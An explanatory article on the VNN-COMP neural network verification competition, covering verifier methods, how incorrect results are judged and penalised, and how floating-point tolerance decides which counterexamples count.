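# Incorrect results by neural network verifiers in VNN-COMP

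## What does VNN-COMP ask a verifier to decide, and how can the answer be wrong?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between neural network verifiers. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property, for example that small changes to a given image never change the predicted class. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every allowed input or to find an input that violates it. The first competition took place in 2020. According to *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), verifiers had by then become so numerous and specialised that practitioners struggled to choose between them. Many papers proposed a new method together with a new benchmark, which made fair comparison even harder. The founders wanted common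 file formats and problems, and test cases that participants had not seen in advance.

Academic researchers run the competition. The VNN-COMP website lists Taylor T. Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University as general chairs. Several organisers, including both chairs, also enter their own tools. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) invited teams in February and set dates in May for fixing the rules, proposing benchmarks and voting on which to use. Teams submitted their tools by mid-July, and the organisers presented the results on 24 July at a symposium in Lisbon. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that eleven teams entered thirteen tools.

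The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon servers of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with stronger ordinary processors and machines with stronger graphics processors. In 2020 the teams used their own hardware, with 4 to 40 processors, and the reported results were not comparable. The file formats are also fixed. Each network comes as an ONNX file, a widely used format for trained networks, and each property as a VNN-LIB file, a format made for this field. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two are separate so that a verifier can work on the same network file that the deployed system will run, without re-encoding it.

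### The question in an instance

An instance is one verification task, with a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances, such as those that pair one image classifier with a hundred different images, form a benchmark, which the competition scores as a unit. The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks, and its networks had from about a hundred to 138 million parameters.

Every property has two parts, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. In ACAS Xu, a benchmark about collision avoidance between aircraft, one input condition describes an intruder straight ahead and closing in. The matching output condition requires that the network rank neither "strong left" nor "strong right" as the worst manoeuvre. Brix and colleagues write the general problem for a network N, an input condition φ and an output condition ψ:

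for every x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ.

The competition turns this statement around, following the habit of researchers who build logic solvers, and asks whether a violation exists:

there is an x that satisfies φ while N(x) fails ψ.

A VNN-LIB file in VNN-COMP therefore describes a counterexample, meaning an input for which the network violates the property. The answer sat (short for satisfiable) means that such an input exists, so the property is false. Unsat means that none exists, so the property is proved. Anyone who reads the file as a description of the desired behaviour gets both answers backwards. A tool that cannot decide answers unknown, which scores zero, as does a timeout or a crash.

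A network small enough to work through by hand shows what is at stake. It has one input x, one output y and two neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged:

y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

For positive x the second term vanishes and y equals x. For negative x the first term vanishes and y equals −2x. The graph is a lopsided V that reaches 1 at the right end and 2 at the left end. Suppose an engineer needs the output to stay below 2.5. The assertions in the VNN-LIB file then state the opposite:

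```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 2.5))
```

The correct answer is unsat because y never exceeds 2. If the engineer had asked for an output below 1.5, the last line would read 1.5 and the correct answer would be sat, with x = −1 as a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if every unsat answer it gives is true, and complete if it decides every instance, given enough time. A program that always answers unknown is therefore sound, even though it decides nothing. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a method can be sound in theory while bugs make the program that implements it unsound. A few entrants do not aim for soundness. SobolBox, a 2026 entry, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and numerical optimisation, and its developer describes the resulting unsat answers as high-confidence but unsound.

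### How a verifier reaches its answer

Most tools first search for a counterexample, which takes less computation than proving that none exists. The simplest method is to try random inputs. In the example with threshold 1.5, the counterexamples are all the x from −1 to −0.75, an eighth of the allowed range, so ten random inputs will miss them about one time in four. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, starts by trying a fixed number of random inputs.

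Projected gradient descent makes better use of each try. It computes which direction to move the input to bring the output closer to a violation, takes a small step that way, and moves the input back into the allowed range if the step left it. From x = −0.2 the steps lead left to x = −1, where y is 2. From x = 0.5 they lead right to x = 1, where y is only 1, and the search gets stuck because every small step back lowers y. Tools therefore run the method from many starting points at once. But as Brix and colleagues stress, a failed search does not prove that no violation exists. With the threshold at 2.5, every search fails because there is no violation to find, but searches can also fail in the same way when they miss one that exists.

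The second stage tries to prove that no counterexample exists. It relies on bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain the network's values for all allowed inputs. The simplest version uses one interval per neuron. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a weighted sum. To find the lower end, one multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input's interval and each negative weight by the upper end, then adds the products. The upper end is found the same way with the two ends swapped. For ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of the interval.

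In the example, the two neurons receive x and −x, which both lie between −1 and 1. After ReLU, both lie between 0 and 1. The output y is the first plus twice the second, so it lies between 0 and 1 + 2·1 = 3. This interval is correct but too loose to rule out a violation, which needs y ≥ 2.5, and it doesn't show whether y ever gets that high.

No input produces an output of 3, because the first neuron reaches its maximum at x = 1 and the second at x = −1. Interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons depend on the same x, so it allows combinations of values that no input can produce. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this weakness to build difficult test networks from pairs of neurons that receive the same quantity with opposite signs.

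A sharper form of bound propagation keeps part of the connection. Instead of a fixed interval it bounds each neuron by straight lines. When the number z going into a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the tightest upper line is z/2 + 1/2. Putting x and −x into that formula gives

y ≤ (x/2 + 1/2) + 2·(−x/2 + 1/2) = 3/2 − x/2,

and the right-hand side is at most 2 on the allowed range. The term in x has survived, and it is enough to prove unsat for the threshold 2.5. Deep networks are less obliging. Each ReLU whose input can take either sign adds some slack, and over many layers the slack often grows until the final bound decides nothing. A tool that stops here has to answer unknown. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal 2026 entry, does just that: it runs projected gradient descent, then bound propagation, and if neither settles the matter it gives up.

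More advanced tools add a third stage, branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones until each is decided. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe this combination of case splitting and bound propagation as the design of most modern verifiers. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough, even with plain intervals. On the right half, −x is never positive, so the second neuron outputs zero and y is at most 1. On the left half, the first neuron outputs zero and y is at most 2. Both bounds are below 2.5 and the two halves cover all allowed inputs, so the verifier has proved unsat.

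Some tools split the range of an input, as here. Others split on one ReLU at a time, treating the cases where its input is positive and where it is negative separately, which is equivalent in this small network. Either way, a ReLU stops causing slack once the sign of its input is known. However, the number of cases can double with every ReLU on which the tool has to split. A branch-and-bound verifier for ReLU networks can be complete given unlimited time, but it may still end without an answer under a time limit of a few minutes.

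### False unsat, rejected counterexample, unknown

The bookkeeping in branch and bound is simple, but mistakes in it are serious. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure used by the tool that won the 2026 competition. The program keeps a list of regions still to be checked, takes regions off the list and computes bounds for them. If the bounds rule out a violation, the region is finished. Otherwise, the program splits the region in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the program reports the property as verified.

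With a threshold of 1.5, a counterexample exists. The first interval, from 0 to 3, is inconclusive, so the tool splits at zero. In the right half, y is at most 1, so that half is finished. In the left half, the upper bound on y is 2, which is above the threshold, so a correct tool keeps splitting and searching there until it finds a counterexample such as x = −1. If a programming error drops the left half, the list is empty once the right half is finished, and the tool answers unsat. Every bound is valid for its region, but the answer is wrong because the tool never finished checking the region that contains the counterexamples.

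This is a false unsat, meaning an unsat answer to an instance that has a valid counterexample. In a network this small, the initial search would almost certainly have found x = −1 and ended the run before the error could affect the answer. The search is less reliable in large networks, where counterexamples can be rare and hard to reach by following gradients. To test the proving stage of verifiers, Zhou and colleagues had to train networks whose counterexamples such searches miss. Otherwise, the verifiers would have answered sat at once without running the proving stage.

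The same faulty tool also answers unsat for the threshold 2.5, this time correctly. It checked only half of the inputs, but the half it skipped happens to contain no violation. A correct unsat answer is therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound.

In VNN-COMP, a tool that answers sat must submit the input it found as a counterexample, and the organisers check it. They reject the answer if the counterexample is missing, is unreadable or fails the check. The table lists the possible cases for the small network.

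| Violation sought | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 2.5 | unsat | correct |
| y ≥ 2.5 | unknown | undecided, no points |
| y ≥ 2.5 | sat, with x = −1 | rejected counterexample: y is only 2 |
| y ≥ 2.5 | sat, with x = −1.25 | rejected counterexample: y is 2.5, but x lies outside the allowed range |
| y ≥ 1.5 | sat, with x = −1 | correct |
| y ≥ 1.5 | sat, with x = 1 | rejected counterexample: y is only 1 |
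| y ≥ 1.5 | unsat | false unsat |
| y ≥ 1.5 | unknown | undecided, no points |

If a tool answers "sat" with x = 1, its verdict is correct because a violation exists, but x = 1 is not a valid counterexample. The competition checks the counterexample, so a tool can solve an instance correctly and still lose points because it wrote the wrong numbers into its output file.

VNN-COMP counts both false unsat answers and rejected counterexamples as incorrect results. In 2026, each one carried a 150-point penalty, while a correct answer earned 10 points. A false unsat is much worse for the verifier's user, because someone may deploy a network believing that no dangerous input exists. A rejected counterexample raises a false alarm, which can be cleared up by checking the input again. An answer of unknown is not misleading, and it is the right answer when a tool's bounds are too loose to prove a property,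 even if the property is true.

### Why one answer is easy to check and the other is not

Checking a sat answer takes one run of the network. The input x = −1 is within the allowed range. It gives 0 at the first neuron and 1 at the second, so y is 0 + 2·1 = 2, which is at least 1.5. This check works regardless of how the tool found x or how many bugs the tool has. The organisers check networks with millions of parameters the same way, using the program ONNX Runtime, and the only difficulty is deciding how much rounding error to tolerate.

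An unsat answer covers every allowed input, and there are infinitely many numbers between −1 and 1. A computer can represent only finitely many of them, about two billion in the common 32-bit format, so a network with a single input could be tested on every one. But the images in several VNN-COMP benchmarks consist of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 3,072 possible images, a figure with 925 digits and far too many to test. Such a test would also answer a slightly different question, because the running network rounds its results, while solvers, as Roy and colleagues note, often assume exact real arithmetic.

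A verifier's answer could be checked by checking the argument behind it. For the threshold 2.5, the short argument is that the two halves cover the whole range and that y is at most 1 on one half and at most 2 on the other. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) works with verifiers that write down such an argument as a tree of cases. A separate, much simpler program then checks that the splits leave no gap and that each final case is impossible, so it would catch the lost left half. For real networks, these proofs tend to be extremely large, and few verifiers produce them. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) described the usual situation, in which users can test a counterexample on the network but get no evidence for an unsat answer.

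The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this difference by requiring a tool that reports a violation to prove it, while requiring no proof from a tool that answers unsat. The organisers generally do not know the true answer to an instance beforehand, so they identify a false unsat from a valid counterexample found elsewhere, usually by a rival tool.

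## How does the competition decide that an answer is wrong, and what does an error cost?

The organisers of VNN-COMP mark thousands of answers a year without an answer key. According to Ladner and colleagues, when tools disagree, the organisers accept a sat answer if and only if it comes with a valid counterexample. The tool that found the counterexample then gets the points, and every tool that answered unsat has given an incorrect result. If no tool provides a valid counterexample, the unsat answers stand, and any sat answer is an incorrect result.

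In the earlier small network, with the violation y ≥ 1.5, three verifiers might share the bug that drops the left half and answer unsat, while a fourth answers sat with x = −1. The organisers run the network on −1, get 2, and penalise the three, even though they are in the majority. If the fourth tool finds the violation but writes x = 1 into its file by mistake, the network returns 1. The organisers then penalise the only tool with the right verdict and award points to the three that are wrong.

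Since 2026 there has been one exception. A counterexample whose output misses the threshold by at most a ten-thousandth earns full points for the tool that found it, but it does not count against tools that answered unsat. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property that holds exactly as written can fail once a tolerance slightly relaxes its limits, so a tool that proved the original property should not be penalized.

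A few benchmarks have known answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one, SAT ReLU, whose author translated 100 logical formulas into networks. Of these formulas, 50 have a solution and 50 do not. The 2026 organisers write that they will explore using such answers as the ground truth.

### From voting to counterexamples

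The first edition needed no rule for disagreements because it had no ranking that a wrong answer could distort. Brix and colleagues call it a friendly competition with no winner, and each team reported its own results.

In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves and published a ranking. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that some tools unexpectedly contradicted each other. Because a sat answer did not yet have to come with a counterexample, the organisers had nothing to check. They considered two methods for deciding which answers were wrong. Under majority voting, the answer that most tools give counts as true. Under odd-one-out, an answer is wrong only if a single tool gives it and all the others disagree. If at least two tools give each answer, or if only two tools finished and they contradict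 each other, the organisers leave the instance out of the scoring.

The table compares both methods with the current rule, assuming that the instance has a violation and that every tool answering sat has found a valid counterexample.

| Answers | Majority vote | Odd-one-out | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sat, 1 unsat | unsat is wrong | unsat is wrong | unsat is wrong |
| 2 sat, 3 unsat | sat is wrong | instance ignored | unsat is wrong |
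| 1 sat, 4 unsat | sat is wrong | sat is wrong | unsat is wrong |
| 1 sat, 1 unsat | no majority | instance ignored | unsat is wrong |

The third row shows the most serious problem. A tool that finds a violation all its rivals miss has outperformed them, but both 2021 methods would have deducted 100 points from its score. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatching tool may have been correct.

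The method for judging disputed answers also mattered for the ranking. The organisers computed two versions of the scores, which differed in how they subtracted each tool's start-up time. In one version, OVAL led ERAN by 582.0 to 581.1, and changing the method could reverse that order. The organisers gave both tools third place. The scores they printed for each benchmark follow the odd-one-out method, although Brix and colleagues, looking back two years later, describe the 2021 procedure as a majority vote.

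Bak and colleagues ended their report by calling for a standard counterexample format, and the next edition of the competition introduced one. A tool that answers sat must now write the input it found to a file whose syntax resembles VNN-LIB, so that the organisers' scripts can read the input and run the network on it. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) state the burden-of-proof rule in nearly the same words as all later reports.

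Tools still contradicted each other in 2022, but the counterexample files now often showed which one was right. They showed that CGDTest, an entry from the University of Waterloo and the company Borealis AI, had often answered unsat where other tools had found counterexamples. Under the odd-one-out rule, such a tool could escape a penalty whenever a second tool made the same mistake.

### Points and the break-even

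A correct answer has earned 10 points since 2021, except that in 2021 it earned only 1 point if the organisers' own random tests and simple search had already found a violation. In 2021 and 2022, the fastest tool on each instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1, while a tool lost 100 points for an incorrect result. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, raised the penalty to 150 points and dropped the speed bonus, and the scheme has not changed since. An answer of "unknown", a timeout or a crash has always scored zero.

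| Edition | Correct answer | Speed bonus | Incorrect result | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10, or 1 for an easily found violation | 1 or 2 | −100 | 1/11 |
| 2022 | 10 | 1 or 2 | −100 | 1/11 |
| 2023 to 2026 | 10 | none | −150 | 1/16 |

The last column shows how much risk a tool can afford, leaving the speed bonus and the easy violations aside. Suppose a tool has a tentative answer, and let q be the probability that the answer is wrong and that the organisers catch it. Answering unknown earns 0 for certain. Giving the answer earns, on average,

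10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q.

This average is positive when q is below 10/160, or 6.25%. With the old penalty of 100, the average is 10 − 110q and the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. A tool that expected to be the fastest could gain 12 points with the speed bonus, which raised the limit to 12/112, or about 10.7%. In 2021, the limit for an easily found violation was only 1/101, because the tool risked losing 100 points to gain one.

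Here q is the probability that an answer is wrong and the organisers catch it. If an answer is wrong with probability p, and the organisers catch a wrong answer of that type with probability c, then q = p·c. For sat answers, c is close to 1 because the organisers run the network on every counterexample. For unsat answers, c depends on whether some other tool finds a counterexample. If that happens for half of the false unsat answers, a team breaks even when its chance of error is 1/8.

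SobolBox works from samples, so any unsat answer it gives could be wrong. Sound methods avoid this risk, but teams that use them must still weigh a smaller one when they decide whether to enter code they have barely tested.

### Normalisation and the floor at zero

For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by the highest total that any tool reached on it and multiply by 100, so the best tool gets 100. They rank the tools by the sum of these scores, which means that a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. In 2026 the regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The winner, α,β-CROWN, reached 2,344.0.

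How much an error lowers a tool's score therefore depends on the benchmark. The largest benchmark, safeNLP, had 1,080 instances in 2026 and a top total of 10,800 points, so a penalty of 150 points lowered a tool's benchmark score by 1.4. The benchmark cersyve, about safety certificates for controllers, had only 12 instances and a top total of 120. A tool that solved eleven of them and got the twelfth wrong would get 110 − 150 = −40 points. The tool nnenum had three correct answers and one error there, for a total of −120 points.

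The organisers turn negative benchmark totals into zero, as they did in 2021. That year Marabou, a verifier developed mainly at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford, had 34 accepted answers on one benchmark and 26 that the organisers judged wrong. Its total was 340 − 2,600 = −2,260 points, which the competition report shows as 0%.

A tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so its errors there don't reduce the points it earned on other benchmarks. But once its total on a benchmark is negative, further errors there don't lower its score, and a tool with no points to lose can guess without risk. Suppose a tool cannot decide any of the 100 instances in a benchmark. If it always answers unknown, it scores 0. If it always answers unsat, it scores above 0 as long as the other tools refute at most six of its guesses, since 94 · 10 − 6 · 150 = 40. If they refute seven or more,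 its total is negative and it still scores 0.

An error by a leading tool can raise the other tools' scores, because the organisers divide each tool's points by the highest total on the benchmark. This happened in 2026 on SoundnessBench, which Zhou and colleagues built from networks with hidden counterexamples. The tool α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 instances correctly and one incorrectly, and the penalty reduced its points from 590 to 440. Vibecheck, a verifier from Stony Brook University, had only 53 correct answers but no errors, so its 530 points became the maximum and it scored 100. If α,β-CROWN had answered unknown on the instance it got wrong, the maximum would have been 590. Vibecheck would then have scored 89.8, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, would have scored 35.6 instead of 39.6.

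### How 86 errors cost NeuralSAT third place

NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, finished fourth in the regular track in 2026 with 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT with 1,813.6. It missed third place because of its score on safeNLP, a benchmark of two small networks that classify sentences. One of the networks detects when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human.

NeuralSAT proved 390 properties there and found valid counterexamples for 573 others. It earned 9,630 points for those 963 correct answers and lost 12,900 points for 86 incorrect results. Its total was −3,270, and its benchmark score was 0.

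If NeuralSAT had answered unknown in those 86 cases, it would have kept all 9,630 points. The top total on the benchmark would still have been 10,800, reached by both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. NeuralSAT would therefore have scored 89.2 on safeNLP (9,630 as a percentage of 10,800), raising its overall score from 1,725.5 to 1,814.7, 1.1 points ahead of PyRAT. It had eight more incorrect results on SoundnessBench, where it also scored 0 despite 27 correct answers. Answering unknown there too would have added another 50.9 points.

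The last 21 of NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP had no effect on the ranking. After 64 penalties it would still have had 30 points, and the 65th brought its total below zero. Agate, a new tool by the independent developer David Shriver, had 661 penalties and a total of −97,530 points on the same benchmark, and it also received a score of 0.

A tool's total on a benchmark is positive only if it has more than 15 correct answers for every incorrect one, so that errors make up less than 1/16 (6.25%) of its answers. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT exceeded this limit with 8.2% of its answers incorrect, while nnenum was just under it with 6.0%. With 841 correct answers and 54 penalties, nnenum finished with 310 points and a benchmark score of 2.9. If it had answered "unknown" in those 54 cases, its score would have been 77.9. At 100 points per error, the penalty before it was raised in 2023, NeuralSAT would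 have finished the benchmark with 1,030 points and a score of 9.5.

SobolBox lost more from two errors on a small benchmark than NeuralSAT lost from 86 errors on a large one. The two errors were its only incorrect results in the regular track, and both were on cGAN, a benchmark of 21 instances about image-generating networks. Its 19 correct answers there earned 190 points, the two penalties subtracted 300, and its score was 0. If it had answered "unknown" both times, it would have scored 95.0.

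### One penalty for two kinds of error

The reports for 2025 and 2026 count penalties under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. This heading covers both false unsat answers and rejected counterexamples. In 2022, Müller and colleagues still marked the difference in at least one case. The eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, had correctly answered sat, but the submitted version did not save the counterexample. It received the full penalty of 100 points, with an asterisk in the table to show that the result itself was right. CGDTest's 41 penalties in the same table have no asterisk.

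The tables for 2026 have no such marks, and often don't show what went wrong. Two tools solved every instance of safeNLP without a penalty, and they agree that 418 properties hold and 662 are violated. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418, so at most 28 of its 86 errors can be on properties that hold, and at least 58 must be on properties that are violated. In each of those 58 or more cases, NeuralSAT either answered unsat, which would be a serious failure of its proofs, or answered sat and submitted a counterexample that failed the check. The list of individual results marks both kinds of error with a red cross.

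The combined count can badly misrepresent a tool. Agate had 955 incorrect results in 2026, about ten times as many as any other entrant. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission made them invalid. The organisers credited Agate with 254 correct unsat answers, but the penalties outweighed these on every benchmark where it gave them, and its total score was 0.

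Something similar had happened in 2024. In a note added to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) reported that they had penalised NeuralSAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, for correct results in a format that the scripts did not expect. NeuralSAT came last in the regular track with a score of 0, despite 489 correct unsat answers. The organisers later published corrected results in an appendix. NeuralSAT came second in 2025.

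Penalising both errors makes sense for several reasons. If a counterexample is missing or unreadable, the organisers cannot tell from that answer alone whether the tool found a violation or guessed. A valid counterexample from another tool sometimes shows that the verdict was right, but the burden-of-proof rule exists so that nobody has to rely on other tools. An engineer who gets a sat answer without a usable input also has nothing to reproduce or repair. The penalty gives teams a reason to test their output files before the deadline.

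Equal penalties for the two errors are harder to justify. A false unsat does more harm in use than a false alarm, and the competition is less likely to catch it, so the same penalty deters it less. By the break-even formula, if the organisers caught only half of the false unsat answers, the penalty would have to be 310 points instead of 150 to keep the acceptable chance of error at 1/16.

A much smaller penalty would be enough for rejected counterexamples. A tool can check its counterexample before submitting it by running the network on it once, and answer unknown if the check fails. It also has nothing to gain from submitting a false counterexample, because a rejected one would earn no points even without a penalty. In 2021, a sat answer without a counterexample could earn points if enough other tools agreed with it, so the organisers needed a heavy penalty for both wrong sat and wrong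 unsat answers. They kept the heavy penalty for sat answers when counterexample files removed much of the reason for it.

Separate penalties would not help on a small benchmark where one false unsat already reduces a tool's score to zero, the minimum, so a higher penalty would have no further effect. Separate counts would be easier to introduce, since the organisers' scripts have both the tool's answer and the result of the counterexample check. Readers could then see whether a tool with dozens of penalties had given false proofs or only written faulty files.

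## When does a counterexample count as valid?

Every tool that answered unsat loses 150 points if there is a single valid counterexample, so the way the organisers check counterexamples matters a great deal. Running the network once is enough to check most of them. But when a value lies very close to a limit, rounding determines which side it falls on, and more than 400 penalties in 2025 depended on such cases.

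### From the file to the verdict

A counterexample file lists a value for each network input, followed by the output values the tool computed. For the small network from the first section and the violation y ≥ 1.5, the file might list −1 for the input and 2 for the output. The organisers' script uses only the input.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, some tools had omitted the outputs, and others had reported outputs that differed from what ONNX Runtime computed. The rules did not make clear how to treat either case, so the organisers discarded all reported outputs and judged only the inputs. They did the same in 2026. A tool that submits x = −1 with a wrong output of 3 therefore still gets its points, while a tool that submits x = 1 with an invented output of 2 gets none. Requiring the reported outputs to match would also have forced the organisers to set a tolerance.

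The input can change slightly when the tool writes it to a text file and the organisers read it back. A 32-bit floating-point number may need up to nine significant decimal digits to be recovered exactly. A tool that prints only six digits turns 0.33333334 into 0.333333, so the organisers test a different input from the one the tool tested.

ONNX Runtime then computes the network's output for this input, and the script checks the input and output against the specification. The specification often lists several alternative violations. The counterexample only has to satisfy one of them, but it must meet every condition within that alternative. For example, if an image classifier has ten classes and the correct one is class 0, there are nine alternatives, one for each other output being at least as high as output 0.

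### Why the same input gives different outputs

Computers store most numbers only approximately. According to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a 32-bit number has 23 bits for its significant digits and a 64-bit number has 52. Even simple decimals such as 0.1 can't be stored exactly in either format.

A counterexample can pass or fail depending on numerical precision, even when neither the tool nor the checking script has a bug. For negative x, the small network outputs −2x, so if the violation is y ≥ 1.4, the input x = −0.7 gives exactly 1.4 and is a valid counterexample in exact arithmetic. A tool that uses 64-bit numbers gets the same result, because doubling its stored value for 0.7 gives its stored value for 1.4. In 32-bit arithmetic, the closest number to 0.7 is about 0.699999988, so the network returns about 1.399999976. If the checking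 script stores the threshold as a 64-bit number, the output is about 0.000000024 too low and the counterexample fails. If the script also rounds the threshold to 32 bits, the two values are equal and the counterexample passes.

The specification could in principle state which kind of arithmetic counts. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no way to do this, but version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, lets whoever writes a property declare number types.

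The order of additions matters too. Slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2025) illustrate this with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1. Above 2⁵³, a 64-bit floating-point number can represent only even integers. If a computer adds 1 to 2⁵³, the result rounds back to 2⁵³, and adding the second 1 has no effect either. If it adds the two ones first, it gets the correct answer, 2⁵³ + 2. The slides also test for precision with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

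A neuron in a large network often adds up thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum among many small computing units and then combines their partial results, while a CPU adds the products in a different order. The totals usually differ only in their last digits, because real networks rarely add numbers as different in size as 1 and 2⁵³.

Processors can also compute the same formula in different ways. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to compute 1.01 · 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the machine rounds this to 1.02 before subtracting, it gets 0. If it multiplies and subtracts in a single step, as many processors can, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0001. Software libraries choose between such methods depending on the hardware, so the same program can produce different outputs on two machines.

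None of this matters for a counterexample that violates the property by a wide margin. For the violation y ≥ 1.4, the input x = −1 gives an output of 2, and no plausible rounding error will bring that below 1.4. However, search methods often stop at the first violation they find, which can be narrow.

### Two rankings for 2025

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told the participants in November in an email, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, four months after the organisers had presented the results. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not seen the problem in earlier competitions. They published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample had to violate the specification with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, while the second allowed it to miss by up to 10⁻⁶.

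The table compares the two for the regular track. "Errors" are incorrect results, and the unsat and sat counts include only answers that earned points.

| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, 10⁻⁶ | Unsat, zero tolerance | Unsat, 10⁻⁶ | Sat, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 1,055 |
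| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 | 317 |

A tolerance of one millionth raised the total number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. All 433 additional errors were unsat answers that had previously earned points. Each affected tool lost as many unsat answers as it gained errors: 382 for SobolBox, which estimates output ranges from samples, 19 for NNV, 18 for CORA, 12 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT.

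All 433 answers come from four of the 16 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tool | Unsat answers that became errors | Benchmark score, zero tolerance | Benchmark score, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | SobolBox | 382 | 64.4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNV | 19 | 100.0 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 18 | 36.0 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 12 | 84.0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | PyRAT | 2 | 100.0 | 68.7 |

Despite the hundreds of new errors, only NNV and nnenum changed places. NNV had been 56.1 points ahead and ended up 43.5 points behind. Nearly all of that change came from CIFAR-100, an image classification benchmark, where NNV's 190 unsat answers had given it the highest total. Its points there fell from 1,900 to −1,140 after 19 of those answers were refuted.

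α,β-CROWN gave the same answers in both rankings but gained 33.1 points, because the maximum on CIFAR-100 and MetaRoom fell to its own total. That gave it 100 on all 16 benchmarks. SobolBox had twenty times as many new errors as NNV and lost a third fewer points, since its errors were all on one benchmark, where its score could not fall below zero.

### Contradictory answers that both scored

Every tool kept all its sat answers at zero tolerance, and none received an extra penalty, although one would expect a stricter check to reject some counterexamples. The tables for the individual benchmarks explain this result.

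CIFAR-100 had 200 instances. At zero tolerance, α,β-CROWN got points for 29 sat answers and NNV for 190 unsat answers, and neither had any errors. Those 219 answers overlap on at least 19 instances, where the organisers gave points both for claiming a violation and for claiming to have proved there was none. With the tolerance, NNV lost exactly 19 answers. MetaRoom, a benchmark on recognising objects from a moving camera, had 100 instances. There α,β-CROWN got points for 5 sat answers and PyRAT for 97 unsat answers, an overlap of at least 2, and PyRAT lost exactly 2 answers with the tolerance.

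The zero-tolerance ranking was therefore less strict than its name suggests. A counterexample that narrowly failed the exact check apparently kept its 10 points but could not refute another tool's unsat answer. Under the tolerance of one millionth, these counterexamples could refute unsat answers, which explains why the unsat totals changed while the sat totals did not.

A check that actually rejected near misses would have penalized the winner, α,β-CROWN. It submitted counterexamples for all 50 SoundnessBench instances, and at least 18 of them were near misses, since they failed to refute CORA's 18 unsat answers. With 18 penalties, its total on this benchmark would have been at most 32 · 10 − 18 · 150 = −2,380 points, although all 50 of its verdicts were right.

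Every instance of SoundnessBench has a violation by design, so the 30 unsat answers from CORA and NeuralSAT were false, and the tolerance led to the correct verdicts. At zero tolerance, those answers earned 300 points. CORA's entire score of 36.0 on the benchmark came from false answers. For the other three benchmarks, the correct answers are unknown, and some of the refuted unsat answers may have been correct for the property exactly as written.

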